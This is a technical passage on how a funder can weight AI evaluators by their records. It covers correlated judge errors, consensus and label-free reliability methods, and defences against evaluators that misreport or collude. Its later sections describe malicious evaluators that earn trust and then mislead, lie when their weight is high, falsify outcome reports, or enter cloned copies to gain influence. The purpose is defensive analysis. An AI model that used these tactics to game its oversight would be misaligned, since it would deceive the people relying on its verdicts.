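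The ranking can reverse with much less overlap than this. Y overtakes X once the additional errors it shares with the reference exceed half of its additional errors. Here Y makes 5 percentage points more errors than X, so the threshold is 2.5 points more shared errors than X has, or 4.5% of all cases in total. At that threshold, Y shares 30% of its errors with the reference, compared with 20% by chance, and the correlation between their errors is just over 0.1.

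The worst case is when the evaluators are better than the reference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider models that are right whenever the reference is right, and sometimes also when it is wrong. The reference then shares all of their errors, so s = e and the disagreement is ε − e. The fewer errors a model makes, the more it disagrees with the reference, so the ranking is exactly reversed. A perfect evaluator would have an observed error rate of 20%, while one that copied all the reference's mistakes would have zero.

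Real models are not ordered this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues cite a finding by Mania and colleagues that when one classifier is better than another, it tends to be better on most individual cases. To test the effect in practice, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to judge the ten models that led that test in July 2024. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one, though it was not fully reversed.

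A high rate of agreement with humans does not rule this out. If a judge agrees with the truth on a fraction r of cases, its estimate of a model's accuracy can be up to 1 − r too high or too low. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if their accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). A judge with 95% agreement could therefore misrank two evaluators whose accuracies are nearly ten points apart.

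### How many judges a panel is worth

The funder could use a panel of AI models as the reference in the hope that their errors cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how far they do. Nine models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, for instance by stating whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label was treated as correct. On the main dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs.

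The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes, which comes from survey sampling, is

k/(1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9/(1 + 8·0.391) = 2.18. Five of the nine already provide 1.96 on average, and no number of judges with the same average correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent apart from the difficulty of the items, about 0.02% would have been wrong. A funder that used only unanimous verdicts as references would therefore still have included many shared errors. Ambiguous items explain little of the shared error, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

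Choosing a reference from a different developer also helps little. Pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the average correlation to 0.456.

Correlations of this size could hide most of the difference between two evaluators such as X and Y, and could even reverse their ranking if one resembles the reference more than the other. If both had a correlation of 0.39 with the reference, X would still score better, but by 1.2 percentage points instead of the true five. If X had the lowest correlation in the panel, 0.16, and Y the highest, 0.60, X would disagree with the reference 22% of the time and Y only 12%.

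*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the study to 32 models on the same kinds of task. By the same formula, the panels were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, so adding 23 judges made almost no difference. On a different task, judging whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, another panel of 32 was worth 1.68 votes.

The answer depends on what the panel is for. If people split 60 to 40 on an item, a funder may want the panel to reproduce that split, not just the majority label. Li and colleagues compared the models' distribution of labels with that of the human annotators, and found that between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item would have come equally close. A third measure, based on how varied the models' deviations from the human labels were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. But variety alone doesn't make a panel accurate, because its members can be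 wrong in many different ways.

Panels chosen for both accuracy and variety did somewhat better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, this raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the third measure by 25% to 56%. The swaps replaced models ranked 1st to 6th in accuracy with models ranked 15th to 32nd. The strongest models made many of the same mistakes. A funder would need human labels to find such replacements.

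### Why debiasing saves at most half the audits

Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, uses audits to correct a biased reference. The remaining question is how many audits the AI verdicts save.

Let ρ be the correlation between whether an evaluator is right and whether the AI reference agrees with it. Dorner and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen audits, no unbiased method can make n audits worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) audits, even with unlimited AI verdicts. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the reference is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluator. In that case, the AI verdicts can at most double the value of the audits.

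The factor of two arises because the reference makes at least as many errors as the evaluator. Even if it catches every error the evaluator makes, at least half of their disagreements are false alarms. Only an audit can distinguish these from real errors, so when errors are rare, about half of the original uncertainty remains.

The actual saving is often much smaller. If an evaluator is right 90% of the time, the reference is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, ρ² is 0.17. Then 500 audits with unlimited AI verdicts are worth about 600 audits alone.

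Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no scores, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but it remained below a factor of two for the strongest models.

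The limit is looser if the reference is more accurate than the evaluators. If it makes half as many errors as an evaluator, each audit could be worth up to four. Such a reference is plausible where checking is easier than judging in advance. For example, an AI that reads a project's final report has an advantage over evaluators that saw only the proposal.

### Scoring against the panel's own consensus

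Some systems use no separate reference and score each evaluator by how closely it agrees with the rest. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, describe such a rule for networks in which independent operators run language models for pay. A random sample of evaluators scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the network combines their scores into a consensus. An evaluator's deviation d is the distance between its score and the consensus, divided by 10. Its weight then changes as follows:

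w ← clip(w·(1 + λ(0.5 − d)), w_min, w_max).

Here λ is a learning rate, and "clip" keeps the weight between a floor and a cap. The rule resembles the linear version of multiplicative weights, but it raises an evaluator's weight whenever d is below 0.5. An evaluator loses weight only if its score is more than five points out of ten away from the consensus.

Most evaluators are closer than that nearly all the time. The five evaluators that Tian and colleagues tested had average deviations between 0.09 and 0.21. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the cap is twice the starting weight. An evaluator with a constant deviation of 0.09 gains 4.1% per round and reaches the cap after 18 rounds. One with a constant deviation of 0.21 gains 2.9% per round and reaches it after 25. From then on the two have the same weight, so the weighted average is an ordinary average.

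Without the cap, the constant 0.5 would do little harm. It multiplies every weight by nearly the same factor, which cancels when the funder computes the shares, so the evaluator with the smaller deviation would still gain share. The cap prevents this because the largest weight stops growing when it reaches the cap, while the others keep rising towards it. Tian and colleagues report that the weights tended to reach the cap, and that in their simulated attacks the weighted average performed almost the same as the unweighted average. They suggest calibrating the rule so that typical deviations don't make weights grow steadily. One way would be to replace 0.5 with the panel's average deviation in each round.

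A better-calibrated rule would still reward agreement rather than accuracy. One of the five evaluators tended to give worse answers higher scores. Its scores had a correlation of −0.487 with a rough measure of the truth, based on how many words an answer shared with a model answer. But they deviated from the consensus by only 0.21 on average, so the rule would have increased the evaluator's weight.

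Whether consensus scoring works depends mainly on whether the evaluators err independently. Suppose one of five evaluators errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the other four on 20%, and the majority of all five serves as the reference. If they all err independently, the best evaluator disagrees with the majority 11% of the time and each of the others 19%, which is close to their true error rates. But if the other four are copies of one model and give identical answers, they always form the majority and never receive a penalty, while the best evaluator appears to err 26% of the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, although evaluators could also coordinate deliberately.

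A weighted consensus adds a feedback loop. An evaluator that gains weight pulls the consensus towards its own verdicts, which lowers its future penalties. On yes-or-no questions, an evaluator with more than half the total weight always determines the consensus, so it never receives another penalty and can't lose its lead, however bad it becomes. The funder can avoid this by comparing each evaluator with the consensus of the others, but that doesn't help when some evaluators are copies of each other.

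### Inferring reliability without labels

More sophisticated methods use the pattern of agreement between evaluators to estimate how reliable each one is. It may seem impossible to learn who is right without any correct answers, but three evaluators with independent errors are enough. Let cᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error rate of evaluator i. The rate at which evaluators i and j agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is then

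mᵢⱼ = cᵢ·cⱼ.

Three evaluators give three such equations in three unknowns, so c₁² = m₁₂·m₁₃/m₂₃. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The differences m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁² is 0.64 and c₁ is 0.8. The first evaluator therefore errs on 10% of cases, and the same calculation gives 20% for the second and 30% for the third.

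The calculation assumes that the evaluators are generally better than chance, since otherwise c₁ could also be −0.8. It also assumes that their errors are independent. If the first two evaluators are copies that err 20% of the time and the third errs independently 10% of the time, the formula gives the copies an error rate of zero and the third evaluator a rate of 26%.

#### Dawid–Skene

The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, applies this idea to any number of evaluators and categories. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each evaluator gives each answer for each correct label, uses these rates to update the probabilities of the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The method allows for lenient or strict evaluators, but it assumes that they err independently once the correct label is fixed.

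The method gained little in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where the judges' errors were strongly correlated. It lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. It made almost no difference on the remaining two tests.

#### AGORA

Dawid–Skene also needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 separate rates for each evaluator. Ahn reduces this to five numbers in AGORA by using the order of the scale. AGORA assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that an evaluator gives it a rating of at least k with probability

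σ(α·θ − βₖ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The thresholds βₖ describe how lenient the evaluator is. The number α describes how strongly its ratings respond to quality, and its influence on the combined score grows roughly with α². An evaluator that rates at random therefore has almost no influence, while a consistently lenient one can still be useful.

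Ahn tested AGORA on random panels of five language models. When AGORA had only 50 news summaries to learn from, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.545 with human ratings, compared with 0.518 for the plain average and 0.514 for Dawid–Skene. However, AGORA also assumes that the evaluators' ratings are independent given the item's quality. Ahn warns that the combined scores inherit any bias all the judges share. For example, if every model on the panel overrates confident prose, the combined scores will overrate it too.

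#### EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) addresses questions that may have no correct answer, such as how kind a model is. Language models answer the same prompts and judge each other's anonymized answers against a written list of principles. From these comparisons, the method calculates a trust value from each judge for each model. A model's final score is the average of the trust values it receives, weighted by the judges' own final scores.

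This definition is circular but has a consistent solution, the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values. Chang and colleagues describe it as a rotating role in which each judge picks the model with the best answer as the next judge. A model's score is the share of time it spends as judge.

EigenBench assumes that models which follow the principles well are also better at judging whether others do. If this is wrong, its weighting favours the majority's taste. Suppose models A and B each give 45% of their trust to A, 45% to B and 10% to C, while C gives 20% to A, 20% to B and 60% to itself. C would receive 27% of the trust if the judges were weighted equally. It receives 20% with EigenBench's weights, because A and B, which give C little trust, each count for more than C does.

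Prompts strongly affect these scores. Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and the persona accounted for 79% of the variance in trust. A funder that changes an evaluator's prompt should therefore consider treating it as a new evaluator.

#### The No-Data Algorithm

de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tests a single evaluator by questioning it. The method, called the No-Data Algorithm, assumes that the correct label follows from a known list of criteria and a rule for combining them. In each round, the evaluator produces a new case that it considers similar to the one it has just labelled. A verifier then checks one of two things at random: whether the parts of the two cases meet the same individual criteria, or whether the criteria as a whole give the same result for both. An evaluator that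 doesn't understand the task may be able to prepare for one check but not for both. De Wynter's bound on its chance of surviving r rounds is (1/4)^r, or about 1.6% for three rounds.

In a test with strings of zeros and ones, a decision tree passed in 100% of cases for the task it had learned and 5% for an unfamiliar one. The language model o3-mini passed in 81% of cases for the first task and 28% for the second.

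Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't compare evaluators with each other, so errors they share can't distort its results. But it only shows whether an evaluator can apply the criteria it was tested on, which may be the user's guess at the right ones. A funder could use it to check whether an evaluator applies a grant's eligibility rules correctly, but not whether it can predict which vaccines will work, because no list of criteria determines that.

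### A limited number of corrupted verdicts

So far we have assumed that the reference errs at a steady rate. It may instead be reliable except for occasional corrupted verdicts, for example because a software fault reverses some of them or an applicant tampers with a final report. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case. In its model, the true penalties come from a stable random process in which the best evaluator leads by a gap Δ, and an adversary then changes the penalties that the algorithm sees. The amount of corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any evaluator's penalty in that round, so one reversed verdict adds at most 1.

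With a learning rate of Δ/2, the expected regret in terms of the true penalties is at most

4·(ln N)/Δ + 4C,

however many decisions the funder makes. For ten evaluators, a gap of 0.1 and 20 reversed verdicts, this is about 172. The ordinary regret bound also survives corruption if the funder adds 2C, which gives 34 + 40 = 74 for 1,000 grants. That is better than 172, but it grows with the number of grants, and the bound of Amir and colleagues becomes the tighter one after about 15,000.

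No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. If the adversary hides all differences between two evaluators for the first C rounds, the funder can only guess which is better, and will lose about C/2 if one is always right and the other always wrong.

These bounds are of little use for a reference that errs often. At an error rate of 20%, 1,000 verdicts contain about 200 errors, so the added term 4C alone would be about 800. If the errors are independent of the evaluators, the earlier limit of 57 applies instead. The corruption bound is much higher because it covers the case where every error falls where it does the most damage.

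The funder doesn't need to know Δ or C in advance. Amir and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for a learning rate of √((ln N)/t) in round t, but only if the funder recomputes all weights from the total penalties, as under AdaHedge. If it instead multiplies the previous round's weights by the current round's factor, the regret can be of order C/Δ, which is ten times C for a gap of 0.1. With ten evaluators, the learning rate is 0.68 in round 5 and 0.05 in round 1,000. Under the multiplicative update, a false penalty in round 5 would count 14 times as much as a true one in round 1,000, and would keep that influence permanently.

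### Anchor cases

Finding an error that the reference and all the evaluators share requires cases with trusted verdicts, such as measured outcomes or careful human reviews. More AI verdicts or better statistics can't reveal it. Tian and colleagues suggest mixing occasional "anchor tasks" of this kind into the stream, so that an evaluator's weight depends on more than its agreement with the others.

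A moderate number of anchors can reveal when an evaluator shares many of the reference's errors. In the example of X and Y, the reference would be wrong on about 40 of 200 randomly chosen anchors. X would make about 4 of the same errors and Y about 30. The funder would see that Y's low penalty comes largely from its resemblance to the reference.

Showing with 95% confidence that X has a lower error rate than Y takes only slightly more anchors, about 235 by a normal approximation, if X and Y also err independently of each other. Using the AI verdicts as well hardly reduces this number. If the funder combined them with the anchors through the full correction of prediction-powered inference, it would need more anchors, about 530, because the reference is so often wrong when X and Y disagree. With the best possible weighting of the AI verdicts, it would still need about 220.

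Anchors are also useful when the reference changes. Suppose the funder replaces its reference with a new version that errs on 10% of cases instead of 20%, still independently of X. X's observed error rate falls from 26% to 18% although X hasn't improved. This doesn't harm comparisons within a round, since all evaluators are scored against the same reference. But a new evaluator that joins after the change, with a true error rate of 15%, will have an observed rate of 22% and look better than X did under the old reference, even though it is worse.

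The funder can compare evaluators from different periods by having each grade the same anchors. It should also have every new reference grade these anchors before relying on it, because a new reference may share more errors with some evaluators than the old one did. With 200 anchors, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the funder would notice a rise to 20% but probably not one to 12%.

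The anchors have to stay secret, or new models may learn the answers from their training data. The funder can limit this risk by replacing half of the anchors each year. Successive sets then share half their cases, which the funder can use to check whether the new set is harder than the old one.

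## Evaluators that misreport or act together

If the funder pays developers according to their evaluators' shares of the weight, or publishes a ranking of the evaluators, developers have a reason to train their models for high weight instead of accuracy. A model trained this way may report a figure that differs from its best estimate. Some developers may also want the funder to make bad decisions, or may enter the same model many times.

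### When honest reports cost weight

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies evaluators that forecast yes-or-no outcomes and report whatever maximises their expected weight. Suppose such an evaluator believes a project has a 60% chance of success, and its penalty is the absolute difference between its forecast and the outcome. Its expected penalty is 0.6·0.4 + 0.4·0.6 = 0.48 if it reports 60%, but only 0.40 if it reports 100%. It will therefore report 100% for every project it thinks more likely than not to succeed, and the funder cannot tell whether it believes the chance is 60% or 95%.

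Squared error removes this incentive if the funder uses the linear update, w ← w·(1 − η·penalty). The evaluator's expected weight then depends only on its expected penalty, which is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.40 for a report of 100%. More generally, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that an update rewards honesty exactly when the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule.

They also prove that proper rules withstand collusion, but only in the sense that colluders cannot raise the sum of the weights each expects under its own beliefs. Suppose two evaluators with equal weights believe that a project has a 40% and an 80% chance of success. If both report honestly, their squared errors add up to 0.40 if the project succeeds and 0.80 if it fails. If both report 60% instead, the totals are 0.32 and 0.72. Their combined weight is higher than under honest reporting either way,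 although neither has learned anything about the project.

Hedge's exponential factor can also reward misreporting, even with squared error. Because exp(−η·penalty) is convex, an uncertain penalty gives a higher expected weight than a certain penalty with the same average. At η = 0.5, an evaluator that believes success is 70% likely maximises its expected weight by reporting 75%. At η = 0.136, it would report 71%.

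With graded welfare, the same effect favours gambles. Suppose a seed project is sure to produce a welfare of 0.5, while a vaccine produces 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The funder wants an evaluator to back the vaccine only if its chance of working is above 50%. Under Hedge, a selfish evaluator backs it at any chance above 44% if η is 0.5, or above 48% if η is 0.136.

If the funder measures losses by absolute error, it cannot have both honest reports and the usual guarantee. The standard rule of following the side with more weight has at most about twice the best evaluator's loss in the long run when evaluators are honest, but this can rise to four times when they are selfish. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found a truthful rule that lowers the limit to 2 + √2, or about 3.41, and a randomized truthful rule that lowers it to 2.62. They prove that no truthful weight-update rule can make the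 average regret vanish in the worst case, and that untruthful ones can't either under mild technical conditions.

Typical cases may be much better. In a simulation with ten evaluators that switched between being well and badly informed, the truthful rules came within about 0.3% of the best evaluator's loss after 200,000 rounds. The standard rule, with evaluators that reported only 0 or 1, still had a loss 14% higher than the best evaluator's. A funder that uses squared error for both its own losses and the weights avoids the conflict, as long as evaluators care only about their weights.

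### Weighted-Score Updates

In practice, an evaluator's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so doubling every weight would change nobody's influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and shows that if evaluators want to maximise their shares, the linear update can reward false reports even with squared error.

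Suppose one of ten evaluators believes that a project has a 50% chance of success, and the other nine all report 0%. If the project succeeds, the nine lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the tenth evaluator's remaining weight is a larger share of the total. A good score therefore raises its share more if the project succeeds, and it gains by reporting a probability above 50%. With equal starting weights, it maximises its expected share by reporting 62% at η = 0.5, or 53% at η = 0.136.

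The problem comes from dividing by the total weight. The solution of Freeman and colleagues, called Weighted-Score Updates (WSU), changes the shares directly:

pᵢ ← pᵢ·(1 − η·(ℓᵢ − g)),

where g is the group's penalty, Σ pᵢ·ℓᵢ. They derived the rule from betting. Each evaluator stakes the fraction η of its share in every round, and it makes a profit if its penalty is below the group's. The gains and losses cancel, so the shares still add up to 1 without any division.

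An evaluator's new share is now a linear function of its own penalty. It therefore maximises its expected share by minimising its expected penalty, which it does by reporting honestly if the penalty is proper, as squared error is. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) uses the same property to identify truthful algorithms in general. WSU also removes the incentive to gamble on the vaccine, because an evaluator's expected share depends only on the average welfare its advice produces.

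With η = 0.5 and penalties of 0.63, 0.21 and 0.42 for A, B and C, WSU gives shares of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, the same as Hedge to two decimal places. Adding the same amount to every penalty does not change the shares, since it raises ℓᵢ and g equally. Unlike Hedge's shares, WSU's depend on more than total penalties.

The regret bound follows from the best evaluator's share, which starts at 1/N, is multiplied by 1 − η·(ℓ − g) in every round, and can never exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives regret ≤ (ln N)/η + η·T. A learning rate of √(ln N/T) minimizes this bound, giving 2·√(T·ln N). For ten evaluators and 1,000 grants, this is about 96, compared with 34 for Hedge. But the bound for Hedge applies to the reports it receives and doesn't measure how much better honest reports would have been.

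Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts of American football games from a competition run by the website FiveThirtyEight. The data covered two seasons of 267 games each, with 302 people forecasting every game in the first season and 375 in the second. The researchers drew random groups of these forecasters and ran each algorithm 50 times per group. WSU's regret was almost identical to that of the linear update, so truthfulness added little regret compared with that update. Hedge did better than both. The test didn't measure how much a funder would gain from truthfulness, because all the algorithms received the same forecasts.

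Regret can be higher if the funder sees only the report of the evaluator it drew. For this case, Freeman and colleagues combine WSU with some uniform random draws. The regret bound grows as T^(2/3), and for ten evaluators and 1,000 grants it is about 1,434, which is more than the largest possible regret. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) proves that the algorithm's regret can grow this fast, so a better analysis could not lower the growth rate. On the football data, though, the algorithm did only slightly worse than a standard one without the truthfulness guarantee.

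#### Evaluators that plan ahead

WSU guarantees honesty only if an evaluator wants to maximise its share in the next round. An evaluator that wants influence later may gain from a false report now, although Freeman and colleagues found only negligible gains in their examples. They proposed a truthful rule for such evaluators, based on the ELF lottery described earlier, but could not prove that its average regret vanishes.

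*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solved this problem with a related rule. Before each decision, the funder holds a new lottery for every past case. In each lottery, the funder picks one evaluator at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is that evaluator's penalty on the case. The funder then follows the evaluator with the fewest points. If an evaluator regards the cases as independent, a lower expected penalty always improves its chances of being followed, whichever future decision it wants to influence.

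Apart from a logarithmic factor, the regret grows as √(T·N), compared with √(T·ln N) for Hedge and WSU. The difference hardly matters with three evaluators, but with hundreds the regret is much larger. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful rule for evaluators that plan ahead can do much better.

### Evaluators that want bad decisions

No scoring rule can make an evaluator honest if it wants the funder to choose badly, because it will accept a loss of weight in exchange for doing enough damage. Such an evaluator can also earn trust first. Suppose its penalty averages 0.3 lower than its only rival's for 200 grants, and then averages 0.8 higher than the rival's. The first 200 grants give it a lead of 60, so it stays ahead for another 60/0.8 = 75 grants. The learning rate determines how large a share of the weight the lead gives it, but not how long the lead lasts.

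At η = 0.136, the attacker starts with 99.97% of the weight, and the funder loses about 60 units of welfare before the rival takes over. But the funder had gained about 55 units by following the attacker while it behaved well, so its regret relative to following the rival throughout is only about 6 units.

This reasoning fails if the attacker waits for more important decisions. If the later grants are ten times larger, but the funder still scores every grant from 0 to 1, the 60 units equal 600 on the scale of the earlier grants. The funder can make penalties proportional to grant size, but this widens their range and slows learning, as it does with rare disasters.

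Fixed Share and discounting both let the rival recover faster. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker stays ahead for 28 grants instead of 75, but can also rebuild its reputation more quickly afterwards. Random audits don't protect against an evaluator that can recognise the audited cases, because it can behave well on those and badly on the rest.

#### Lying only when it pays

A more patient attacker can alternate between truth and lies. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) introduced a model with one honest evaluator, which is right with probability μ, and one malicious evaluator, which always knows the true answer. The group's forecast is the weighted average of their answers. If the attacker must decide in advance when to lie, it cannot raise the group's average penalty in the long run above 1 − μ, the penalty of the honest evaluator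 alone.

*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) lets the attacker respond to the current weights. The attacker lies when its share is at some level ρ and tells the truth after its share drops one step below ρ, so it has more weight when it lies. With a fixed learning rate, this keeps the average penalty above 1 − μ forever. The paper also proves that no strategy can raise the average penalty above 1 − μ² in the long run.

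They conclude that multiplicative weights cannot resist malicious experts, but the damage depends on the learning rate, η. Suppose the honest evaluator is right 90% of the time, and the attacker switches between accurate and false reports when its share of the total weight crosses one half. At η = 0.693, which halves an evaluator's weight after each error, the average penalty rises from 0.100 to 0.115. At η = 0.136, it rises only to 0.103. Other strategies may do more damage, but by Hedge's standard regret bound, the long-run increase in average penalty cannot exceed η/8, or 0.017 at the lower rate.

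A learning rate that falls over time removes even this. Bayraktar and colleagues use √((8·ln 2)/t) in round t and prove that the average penalty returns to 1 − μ. Their proof relies on a theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, which requires the funder to recompute the weights from the total penalties at the current rate. But the update they write down multiplies the previous shares by the current factor, and the result is false for that update.

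Suppose the attacker tells the truth for 810 rounds and then lies for 190. With recomputed weights, it has a lead of about 81 after the first phase. The lead shrinks by 0.9 per round and is gone after 90 lies, so the total penalty over 1,000 rounds is about 100, the same as with the honest evaluator alone. With the multiplicative version, the early rounds count for more, as they do with corrupted verdicts, so the attacker keeps its lead for nearly all of the 190 lies and the total penalty is about 190.

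### False reports about outcomes

An attacker can also falsify the outcomes that determine the penalties. Suppose 1,000 funders use the same evaluators and share their records. A developer could set up fake funders that report excellent results for its own evaluator and terrible results for rival evaluators. If the real funders simply pooled all the reports, the fake funders could decide which evaluator everyone follows.

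*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol in which honest users do nearly as well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones, even if most users are dishonest. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) extends this kind of guarantee to the choice between evaluators. In each round, one funder makes a decision and then reports every evaluator's penalty, truthfully or not.

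1. For each pair of an evaluator and a funder, keep a number z between 0 and 1 that says how far the evaluator participates in that funder's decisions.
2. When a funder has to decide, multiply each evaluator's common weight by its z for that funder, and use the results to compute the shares.
3. After the report, charge each evaluator z·ℓ + (1 − z)·g, so that an evaluator with z = 0 is charged the group's penalty g.
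4. Raise z if the evaluator's reported penalty was lower than the group's, and lower it otherwise.

Each evaluator is thus a specialist that learns which funders to be awake for. If a fake funder keeps reporting high penalties for a good evaluator, that evaluator's z for this funder falls towards zero, and the false reports stop affecting its weight.

Fake reports can still raise a bad evaluator's weight, but this hurts the honest funders only temporarily. Suppose the honest funders are doing much worse than they would by always following evaluator B. B could then gain weight steadily by participating only in their decisions, and the learning in step 4 ensures that B does almost as well as it would with that strategy. But by the usual regret bound, no evaluator can outperform the group by much while it participates, so the honest funders can't do much worse than B.

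With N evaluators, U funders and T decisions in total, the honest funders' combined regret is at most of order √(T·(ln N + U)). The method works without identifying the honest funders because the guarantee holds for every set of funders at once. It also covers funders who share a view of welfare, such as those who side with the patients in the earlier dispute.

The additional term U is the price of not knowing whom to trust. The table compares the regret of each honest funder over 100 decisions if there are 1,000 funders and each makes the same number of decisions. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough proportions matter:

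| Situation | 10 evaluators | 1,000,000 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Each funder learns alone | 15 | 37 |
| Shared records, 95% honest, honest ones known | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Shared records, 95% honest, honest ones unknown | 4 | 4 |
| Shared records, 10% honest, honest ones unknown | 15 | 16 |

If most funders are honest, sharing records helps a lot. If 90% of them are fake, a funder that chooses among ten evaluators gains nothing, because finding out which funders to trust takes about as long as finding out which evaluator is best. Sharing would still help a funder that chooses among a million evaluators, for example a million prompts.

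The method also needs full feedback and a separate number for every pair of evaluator and funder. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) extends it to settings with feedback on only the chosen option, and shows how information about relationships can reduce the additional regret. If honest funders are mostly connected to each other, for example through past collaborations, this regret depends on the fraction of their connections that lead to dishonest funders. A developer can easily create a thousand fake funders, but getting established funders to work with them is harder.

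### Copies of one model

Under Hedge with equal starting weights, a developer that enters k copies of its model starts with k times the weight of a single entry. All the copies receive the same penalties, so their combined weight always stays k times that of one copy. This advantage is equivalent to a lead of (ln k)/η in total penalty. At η = 0.136, nine copies have a lead of about 16, so together they still hold as much weight as a single rival when each copy's total penalty is 16 units higher than the rival's. In the earlier example of an attack, nine copies would stay ahead for about 95 grants instead of 75.

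If the funder knows which evaluators are copies, it can divide a single starting weight among them. Nine identical copies that start with a weight of 1/9 each always have the same combined weight as one evaluator. If the copies have slightly different prompts, their combined weight is the average of the weights each would have had alone.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, cap the joint weight of such groups instead. Their system combines the answers of several AI agents to the same question, and treats agents that run on the same model as a clone group. If a group has m members and the largest weight among them is w, the group's total weight cannot exceed

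w·(1 + 0.15·(√m − 1)).

Three equally weighted copies therefore count for at most 1.11 times as much as one, nine for 1.30 times and a hundred for 2.35 times. If the members' weights exceed the cap, the system reduces them proportionally. It then selects a fixed number of agents to decide the answer, with no more than three from any group if possible.

MiniRep also examines each new answer before counting it, so a good reputation alone does not give an agent influence. It scores the answer by its agreement with the others, counting each clone group as one source, and by the assessment of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. Another small model checks for signs of manipulation. If an answer looks suspicious, MiniRep immediately removes most of the agent's weight and keeps it lower for some time.

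Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. The attackers coordinated on a wrong answer, made small changes to correct solutions, or behaved well at first and attacked later. With different mixes of models and choices of attackers, there were 112 attack conditions per dataset. The table compares MiniRep's average scores with those of the best of seven other methods, which included simple majority voting and four established reputation systems:

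| Task | No attack, best other | No attack, MiniRep | Attack, best other | Attack, MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH), accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming (HumanEval Pro), tasks solved | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Recognising emotions (GoEmotions), F1 score | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

MiniRep was clearly better only in mathematics, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions. But its advantage there was about 7.5 percentage points with or without an attack, which suggests that most of the advantage came from recognising good answers rather than resisting manipulation. The tests compared complete systems, so they don't show how much the cap on clone groups contributed.

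Zhang and colleagues report eight conditions on the programming tasks in which attackers first built up trust. MiniRep beat the best other method in five, tied in two and lost in one. The differences were one to three tasks out of 100, which could easily be luck.

The cap also depends on knowing which agents are copies. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry lists the model behind each agent, but a developer that wants more influence has a reason to register its copies under different names. The funder could look for evaluators that make the same mistakes on audited cases, but these may not belong to the same developer, because models from different developers often share errors without any coordination. The check would still identify evaluators that add little independent information.

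## What weighting evaluators by their record has gained in tests

Hedge guarantees that a panel will do almost as well as its best member, but not that it will beat the usual alternative of weighting every evaluator equally. The results mentioned so far don't settle whether learned weights do better than equal ones. AGORA's advantage over a plain average was small, the online mixture of experts did not always beat its best single model, and MiniRep changed much besides the weights.

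Hedge updates its weights after every outcome, whereas many researchers fit the weights once, on labelled cases. A gain from fitted weights shows that some evaluators deserve more influence than others, but weights updated after each outcome might still adjust too slowly to be useful.

### Weights updated after each trial

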